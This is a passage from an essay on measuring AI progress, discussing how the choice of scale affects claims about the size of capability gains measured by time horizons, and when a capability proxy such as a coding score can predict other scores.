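Lewis's objection applies most strongly to claims about the size or speed of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed means little without a stated scale. The time horizon forecast by Ho and colleagues can at least be tested, because it predicts the length of tasks, but it relies on a trend that is linear on the scale they chose.

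### Prediction from a proxy

A measure can be useful for prediction without being the ability itself. A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that engineers routinely use quantities they can measure to predict the outcomes they need, and keep checking where the predictions fail. In the invented example at the start of this section, coding and history scores share only a trend over time. Forecasting a model's history score from its coding score still gives a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 21 points without any information about the model.

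Forecasting a model's history score from its coding score works because developers keep improving both skills at the same pace. If a developer trains a model heavily on code and raises its coding score by 20 points without changing its history score, the forecast for history will be about 19 points too high. Among models of the same generation, coding scores don't help predict history scores.

Ruan and colleagues could forecast the scores of 20 later base models, even if their first component is partly a measure of scale, because developers had built those models in much the same way as the earlier ones. Such forecasts would begin to fail in the circumstances Krakauer describes, where developers specialise. Someone who relies on a capability index can check for this by taking models of similar size released within a few months of each other and seeing whether the index still predicts which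 of them does better on a test it doesn't include.
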